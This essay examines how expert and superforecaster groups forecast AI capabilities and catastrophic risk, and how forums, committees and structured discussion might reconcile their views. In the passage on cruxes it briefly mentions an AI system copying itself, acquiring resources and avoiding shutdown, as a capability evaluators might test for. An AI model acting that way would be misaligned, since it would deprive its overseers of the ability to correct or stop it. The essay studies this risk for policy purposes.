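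Some of the governments there had a stake in the forecasts. Before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, told UN News that developing countries fear AI is developing so quickly that they may never catch up if they fall behind (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*). Whether they are right depends partly on how fast capabilities improve over the next few years. A forum could ask forecasters for the probabilities of different rates of improvement by a date that matters to a finance ministry.

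### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute asks LEAP's members for numerical forecasts every month. It picked the kinds of expert it thought policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to Murphy and colleagues, it drew up lists of highly cited AI researchers, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Invited experts could also recommend others.

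In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

Of the 4,013 experts on the lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey. The other 59 of the 339 participants came in by other routes, such as recommendations. The rate was lowest for industry, at 3.5% (57 of 1,640). Employees of top AI companies made up 18% of the people the institute first set out to reach but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those it set out to reach and 28% of those who answered.

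The institute corrects for uneven response rates by giving more weight to the groups that responded least, and its main results hardly change. The correction helps if the company employees who answered resemble those who did not, but it can't recover private information that only the non-respondents have.

Each survey has five or six questions. Participants see past data and how each question will be resolved, then give their forecasts and write down their reasons. For a yes-or-no event, they give a probability. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, they usually give three values that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute can then distinguish an expert who is unsure from one who is confident but disagrees with everyone else. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

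Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, while members of the public get $8 per survey. If everyone answered all twelve surveys, these fees would total about $870,000 a year, not counting staff costs and prizes. The institute awards accuracy prizes using scoring rules that reward honest reporting. It also rewards the strongest written explanations, which people and language models judge by criteria it keeps secret to prevent gaming.

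The institute plans to run the surveys for at least three years and, from the second year, to repeat earlier questions. It can then see whether the experts who still respond have changed their minds. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first survey to the second, and by 4% from the second to the third.

LEAP's reports also show how much experts disagree. LEAP asked them what share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%. The researchers publish such ranges along with the main arguments on each side. Participants can then compare their answers with other people's, but they don't have to respond to anyone else's reasons.

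Officials read LEAP's results but have no formal role in it. Most of its policy experts work at research organisations such as Brookings and RAND. The institute takes ideas for questions from academic papers, policy reports, forecasting websites, public statements by AI leaders, its academic advisers and the participants themselves. Murphy and colleagues do not mention requests from governments. A minister who has to decide by 2028 whether to build a new data centre or retrain civil servants can find a relevant question in LEAP only if someone else thought to ask it.

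### Committees of officials

Congress gave the job to officials instead. Section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary of defence can add representatives of military "innovation centers", which seems to be the only way for anyone from a company or a university to join.

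The committee's duties include analysing the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons. It also has to assess how rivals of the United States might use AI, and to write a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than any that exist today. Its members need capability forecasts to do this, but Congress did not ask them to state probabilities, record where they disagree, or check their forecasts later.

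Congress did not define AGI in the act either, though an earlier draft defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The members will therefore have to agree on their own definition before they can compare forecasts.

The committee's members must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report will be public, except for any findings they put in a classified annex. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, so it won't be able to check any forecasts its members make for 2030.

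It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found that as of 30 June no public material showed whether the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either fact, so the lack of public material may mean little. No announcement or publication from the committee had appeared by November.

In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. In his letter, published in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he suggested questions for the committee, including how well the United States can predict what Chinese AI systems will do before their developers release them, and whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting lead. These questions are more specific than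 "when will AGI arrive?" and are good examples of what decision-makers want from forecasters.

Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee will have enough time or support. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members already have full-time jobs running the armed forces. They may hand the work to subordinates, who could write something that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later. But similar committees have pushed the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, and a few interested members of Congress could keep pressing for action.

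President Trump announced another group of officials, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three deputies, including Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering. Michael's office also has a seat on the Pentagon committee, so the two groups could easily share forecasts if both are active.

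The task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists several outside participants, including the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. It says the group's charter covers AI risks, how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and the federal response to them. It does not list forecasting among the group's tasks.

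The White House could extend the force's work or pass it to a government agency. But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, so its future depends on the president. A congressional committee would have a firmer basis. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one because of the danger from automated AI research, but the committee is still a proposal.

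### Which functions each body has

In the table, "none found" means public descriptions of the body do not mention the function. "Not required" means Congress did not ask for it, although officials could still choose to do it.

| Body | Standing | Officials present | Numerical forecasts | Dissent recorded | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, yearly with updates | Government-nominated advisers, not always officials | Quotes other people's | Yes, in the text | None found |
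| UN scientific panel | Yes, yearly with briefs | No, members serve in a personal capacity | None found | None found | None found |
| UN Global Dialogue | Yes, next session in May 2027 | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| LEAP | Yes, monthly for at least three years | No set role | Yes | Yes, as ranges and written reasons | Yes, as questions resolve |
| Section 1535 committee | Until the end of 2027, if it exists | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not required |
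| Super Intelligence Force | No, 120 days unless extended | Yes | None found | None found | None found |

LEAP has every feature listed in the table except the participation of officials. The Safety Report has government-nominated advisers and describes where experts disagree, and the UN brings scientists and officials together every year. None of the six bodies is known to both include officials and score the forecasts they hear.

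Officials seem willing to express forecasts as numbers. In a survey reported in September 2026, dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of the respondents had worked in the Defense Department. Such estimates are hard to score because people would first have to agree on what counts as losing control and by when.

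The existing bodies could fill some of the gap by working together. LEAP's staff could turn one of Senator Banks's concerns into a question with a fixed test and date, such as how far the best Chinese model will trail the best American one on a named benchmark at the end of 2027. The Pentagon committee could then invite the panelists with the highest and lowest answers to debate the question in front of the people who have to plan for the result.

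## Does structured discussion bring forecasters together or make them more accurate?

Structured discussion can make forecasts converge without making them more accurate, and vice versa. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. If the two groups had agreed on the midpoint, around 2032, the experts' forecast would have become less accurate.

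The Brier score shows how the two effects are related. If *n* people give probabilities *pᵢ* with mean *p̄*, and *o* is the outcome, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Forecasters' average Brier score, where lower is better, equals the score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one person gives 20% and another 80% to an event that then happens. They score 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. If they talk and both settle on 50%, the average improves to 0.25, but their mean forecast was already 50% and still scores 0.25. A minister who reads only the mean gains nothing from their agreement unless the discussion also moves the mean towards the truth.

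### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. They recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and took them through four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

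Nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 yet, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, scoring well if those guesses were close. This rewards people for knowing each other's views, which may or may not correlate with accurate forecasting. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-range questions, but that nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

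These were the median forecasts at the end, with "experts" meaning the roughly 30 who specialised in AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Same | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
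| Same | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups together. Morris, also writing with the institute, reports that people disagreed nearly as much at the end on the questions that had divided them most at the start, such as the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

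Participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower forecasts are better, partly because that top fifth consisted of five people. Superforecasters also beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, and they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025.

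### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants hadn't engaged enough. One participant noticed fewer comments and messages as the months passed. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions would not make up for that.

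The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design and carry out work meant to explain or settle their disagreement. It recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

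The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and they questioned outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, especially ones that would resolve by 2030. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and intervened when online discussions turned combative.

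Rosenberg and colleagues report the forecasts before and after:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the concerned group's median forecast and the skeptics' fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. But three of the six who lowered their forecasts gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without taking part in the discussions, so it's hard to attribute much of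 even this small change to the discussions.

Lack of understanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, participants from each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what that side had written itself. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics had made a similar argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side therefore put the burden of proof on the other, and the skeptics may not have fully recognized this.

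Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubts that more hours would have helped. In the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said there was no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would have agreed after 1,000.

### What the cruxes could and couldn't do

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and also considered some from a separate project on conditional trees (branching sets of conditional forecasts). The organisers turned the 33 most promising into questions that each participant spent about ten minutes on, and chose four for longer study. For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was and how their forecast of catastrophe would change if it happened.

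If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux, a consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U\mid C) + \bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,P(U\mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain crux, perhaps a breakthrough in AI safety, has a 20% chance of happening. If it would lower her forecast to 6.2% by happening, it must raise her forecast to 29.7% by not happening, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. She can expect her forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

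The equation also limits how far skeptics can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later being at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who disagree this much will therefore rarely find a single question that they both expect to bring their forecasts together, since, as the institute points out, they would already disagree less if they had one.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics put the chance of this at about 1%. Karger said that such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less, because years would have passed without this danger appearing. Averaged over both outcomes, learning the answer was expected to narrow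 the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Cruxes might do better in combination, but the organisers did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened at once. The groups also tended to care about different questions. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both groups did care a lot about whether their own peers would change their minds.

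The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in life satisfaction. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

Both the time allowed and the range of outcomes changed in that question, but the time probably mattered more. When the organisers kept the date at 2100 and asked about AI killing more than 60% of people, the concerned group's median was still 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

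The project barely changed the two groups' forecasts, but it did work out what they disagreed about. Many of the skeptics thought AI could go very badly, but much later, whereas a minister might previously have thought they expected it to be safe. Scholars who have tried adversarial collaborations on other subjects report something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said the participants had changed their beliefs and 24% said they hadn't. The remaining 41% or so said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory held.

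### Risk forecasts and capability forecasts

Forecasters in these studies mostly estimated the risk that AI would kill people or ruin civilisation. That risk depends on what AI systems can do, but also on their goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well governments respond. A capability forecast leaves most of that out, so the failure to converge on risk doesn't mean forecasters would also fail to converge on capabilities.

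The groups in the 2023 project already agreed about one important capability. The median skeptic put the chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. But because 2100 is so far away, someone who expects such a system in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both answer 90%. Karger also suspects that the groups pictured different things when they read the definition.

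A survey after the 2022 tournament suggests that agreeing on whether AGI will arrive by 2070 would remove only part of the disagreement about extinction risk. When the organisers told participants to assume that AGI would arrive by then, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. This evidence is rough because fewer than 25 experts answered and the two surveys defined extinction slightly differently.

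If Karger and colleagues are right that people hold to their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong, discussion should work better on capability questions that resolve within a year or two. The tournament does little to test this, because its experts and superforecasters often agreed on short-range AI questions anyway. A forum could test it by choosing near-term questions on which its members strongly disagree at the start.

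Agreement on capability forecasts would not necessarily bring agreement about policy. Near-term progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux for the 2023 participants, so forecasters in a forum might come to agree on what AI will do by 2028 and remain as divided as before about how dangerous it is.

### Delphi, IDEA and forecasting teams

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration relied heavily on open argument. Two older procedures control more tightly what people see and when they answer. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed during the Cold War, the experts usually never meet:

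1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer privately and give their reasons.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers, again privately.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much, and reports the final ones, often as a median.

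The IDEA protocol keeps the private answers but lets people talk between them. Its name stands for the four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate, usually with a lowest and highest plausible value.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence, question each other's reasoning and check that they have read the question in the same way.
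3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula.

Some organisers run Delphi until the experts reach a consensus. IDEA does not require the experts to agree, which suits a forum that also has to report its members' doubts. During IDEA's discussion step, the experts would also catch many of the wording problems that make capability forecasts conflict.

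Some evidence suggests that structured discussion improves accuracy. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) cite work by Hemming and colleagues and by Dezecache and colleagues in which it improved the forecasts of human groups. Dezecache and colleagues found that small groups predict the future better than individuals and crowds. Schneider and Schramm also cite two studies, led by Hanea and by Fraser, in which discussion improved experts' calibration even when all the experts had the same background material. This suggests that discussion may do more than share facts, perhaps by helping people notice mistakes in how they use the facts they already have. But Schneider and Schramm do not give the sizes of these effects, which a forum's organisers would need to judge whether the improvement is worth the experts' time.

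The best-known evidence on teams comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, an entrant that Tetlock helped to lead, randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in teams, and the teams made more accurate forecasts. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger told Rodriguez that the project's ordinary volunteers were as accurate as experts in some fields, and perhaps more so. He added that the project did not study how good their explanations were, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from a group of strangers without an explanation.

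The evidence on structured discussion, like that on forecasting skill in general, comes mostly from short-range questions, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe as geopolitical ones up to two years ahead. In one competition that included superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts' forecasts over 25 years beat simple extrapolation from past rates on some types of question, but were much less accurate than short-range forecasts. For a forum on AI, the case for structured discussion is therefore fairly good for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores but mostly untested for forecasts of AGI in 2040. Similarly, the MIT researchers' three Delphi rounds with 272 experts can show whether the experts' answers moved closer together, but not whether they became more accurate.

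### Does discussion make people conform?

One objection to all these procedures is that people in groups tend to conform. A junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one, and someone with an unusual forecast may move towards the middle to avoid looking foolish. The group's answers then look like independent opinions when they aren't. This is worse than if the discussion had no effect, because a minister will probably trust 20 experts more if they agree.

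Private first estimates preserve what each person thought before hearing anyone else, and anonymity hides which estimate came from the famous researcher and who refused to change theirs. Both help, but neither removes the pressure to conform. An anonymous summary still shows where most estimates lie, so anyone who wants to play safe can move there. In a small field, experts may also recognise a colleague's favourite argument without a name attached.

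The AI studies suggest that people resist moving towards their opponents but may well follow their peers. The skeptics and the concerned stayed far apart after months of debate, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. Yet both groups said they would change their forecasts substantially if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence, rather than because of social pressure. That is a sensible reason to follow one's peers, but it could still lead a whole group to the wrong forecast if its members all rely on each other's judgment.

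If a forum keeps its members' estimates from before and after discussion, it can check for conformity once the questions resolve. If the spread between members shrank and their mean forecast became more accurate, they probably learned something. If the spread shrank but the mean was no more accurate over many questions, they mostly just conformed to one another. In that case, the forum should publish the estimates from before discussion, because the later ones would make its members look more certain than they have reason to be.

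### Deliberation among AI forecasters

Schneider and Schramm tested whether discussion also helps language models. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, covering geopolitics, economics, technology and science. All of them resolved after the models' training data ended. The three models in each group first forecast each question separately. Each model then reviewed all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and forecast again.

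Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of the same model. Depending on the condition, the models in a group got either the same background information or different information. Schneider and Schramm graded each group's median forecast by log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | *p*-value |
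|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%. In the second row, this is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Groups made of one model got slightly worse, though chance could explain that. They could also reconsider their forecasts, so a second look alone doesn't seem to be enough. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model may share the same errors, in which case reading each other's reasoning gives them nothing new. This fits the worry about people who discuss AI only with those who agree with them, though three copies of a model are far more alike than any three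 people.

The result is fragile. Only one of the four comparisons is statistically significant, and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having made four. A standard correction would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, and theirs was 0.017. They had also expected discussion to help models pool what they knew, but they could not test this because the background information did not improve the forecasts. The models had only one round of discussion, and the questions resolved within months.

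Newer models may behave differently, but a forum could still use the same design cheaply. It could give its questions to several AI models, record their forecasts before and after they read each other's reasoning, and score both sets alongside its human members' forecasts. Since models can answer hundreds of questions in a day, the organisers could test discussion procedures on them first and use the experts' time only on the ones that work.

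## How can a forum tell real agreement from compromise wording?

Opposing forecasters barely moved towards each other after months of discussion, so the members of a forum on AI will probably not agree on when AGI will arrive. They can still agree on a lot that matters to a minister. But they may sign a sentence only because its wording is loose enough to fit what each of them already believed. To guard against this, the organisers need to know what kind of agreement they are claiming and to question each signatory separately.

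### Four kinds of agreement

People with very different dates for AGI can agree on:

- present facts, such as how much AI companies use their own models to build new ones
- what evidence would count, meaning which observations should change their forecasts, and in which direction
- conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to jobs if AGI arrived by 2035
- actions that make sense under every forecast, such as hiring officials who can test AI systems.

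Suppose Ana and Ben both think AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if AI does nearly all AI research by 2030, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Ana gives that level of automation a 60% chance, so her overall forecast is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%. Ben gives it a 2% chance, so his overall forecast is 6.5%. Her median date is 2035, and his could be decades later.

They still agree on both conditional forecasts. They can accept the same figure for the share of AI research that AI does today, and they both know that Ben should raise his forecast if that share climbs quickly. Both can also support a government team to track the share, Ana because she expects it to rise sharply and Ben because he would want early warning if he were wrong.

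### A workshop on AI that builds AI

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on the automation of AI research. The participants were AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to transform the world within a decade, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who expects much slower change. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following January in *When AI Builds AI*.

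The participants agreed most easily on present facts. AI companies were already using their best models, often before release, to help build the next ones. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A company employee had used AI to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

Participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research accelerates dramatically as AI builds better AI, is possible and that people should start preparing for it. But they disagreed widely about how likely it was and did not settle on strong policy recommendations.

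The experts often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures but mostly don't say which evidence would favour which, so the last column applies their general list of indicators to each one.

| Picture | How far automation goes | Assumption behind it | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
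| Explosion | AI takes over all AI research, which becomes up to 1,000 times as productive | Faster research soon removes each remaining bottleneck | Progress keeps speeding up as AI does more of the research |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but capabilities level off early | Research yields too little to keep the gains compounding | AI does more of the research, but progress does not keep speeding up |
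| Amdahl's law | AI takes over some activities and people keep the rest | The activities AI can't do set the overall pace | AI masters coding and experiments but not choosing research directions |
| Expanding pie | AI keeps taking over tasks, and people keep moving to new ones | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Researchers keep taking on new kinds of task |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI does a fraction *f* of the original work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed-up is

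$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Even if AI did half the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast. People who expect an explosion can accept this formula because they think *f* will keep rising towards 1. Supporters of the Amdahl's law view think *f* will stop well short of 1, while supporters of the expanding-pie view think researchers will keep adding new work that only people can do.

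The formula also shows why one measurement may not settle the argument. A speed-up of two, like METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, could mean that AI does half the work almost instantly, or that it does three-quarters of the work three times as fast. If AI then became much faster without taking on any new tasks, research would stay at twice its speed without AI in the first case and approach four times that speed in the second.

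Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will resolve the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. When models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software tools that developers will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the sceptic can reply that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

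The participants did agree that better indicators would be highly valuable. They suggested measuring whether AI can do long tasks, handle messy ones with unclear goals, and learn new skills on the job. They also proposed testing AI in stages, starting with engineering, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally directing a research programme. The organisers knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages, but the time AI takes to progress through the earlier ones might help predict when it will reach the final stage.

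Other useful signs come from inside companies, such as which tasks researchers delegate to AI and how much less computing power they need to reach the same training result. Some of these signs appear only after the automation has happened.

Some participants disagreed about what would follow even if AI automated AI research. One group thought such a system would be good at most other things too. Another thought it would still need a lot of data and real-world trial and error before it could run a factory or develop a drug, which would give governments time to respond. Researchers could help settle this by checking whether AI systems need less and less data to learn an unfamiliar task.

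The workshop's participants agreed on facts and on the value of collecting evidence, but much less on what that evidence would show. An official could easily mistake agreement that the indicators matter for agreement on how to interpret them.

### What the two camps signed

Larsen, Kapoor and another participant, Nicholas Carlini, later helped produce a more specific agreement. At the workshop, people had looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement. Larsen revised it with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his co-authors on *AI 2027*, and Kapoor revised it with Arvind Narayanan, his co-author on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

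The two sides' forecasts were far apart. Kokotajlo's median forecast for "strong AGI" was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. The term means systems that match or exceed the best people at virtually everything people do, while working faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no dates, but they expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

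Even so, the signatories agreed on eleven points, which include all four kinds of agreement to some degree. On present facts, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people want. Their two conditional forecasts were that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that life will not be normal if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also supported independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and not giving today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

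They agreed least on evidence. All five expected AI to score as well as experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan thought these scores would be weak evidence of whether AI could replace people at work, while the other three, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought some of the tests were important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research.

The signatories often explained what each side meant by a shared sentence. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Kapoor and Narayanan added that their framework might still be useful if strong AGI came gradually. These explanations show readers where the agreement ends, which the eleven headings alone would not.

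Such an agreement can also go out of date. Lifland and his *AI 2027* colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Strong AGI is a different milestone, but someone should ask them whether they would still sign the sentence about 2029.

### Vague terms

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run their office, took the phrase to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

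*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) called for consistent use of a few expressions for odds, but the idea did not catch on. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark) reported a survey in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" but often disagreed about other terms.

Nouns and adjectives can also hide disagreement. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* notes that some people call AI "transformative" if it reorganises a few industries, while others reserve the word for something like the Industrial Revolution. Two experts could both sign "AI will be transformative by 2035" and expect very different economies.

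The simplest test is to ask each signatory privately for a probability. The CSET participants who agreed that an intelligence explosion was "possible" might have had anything from 1% to 50% in mind, and Toner and colleagues published no figures. Whether such a gap matters depends on the decision. If a minister would fund emergency planning at any probability above 10%, forecasters who say 40% and 70% agree for her purposes, but those who say 1% and 50% do not. For words like "transformative", the chair can describe a few borderline cases and ask signatories which ones count.

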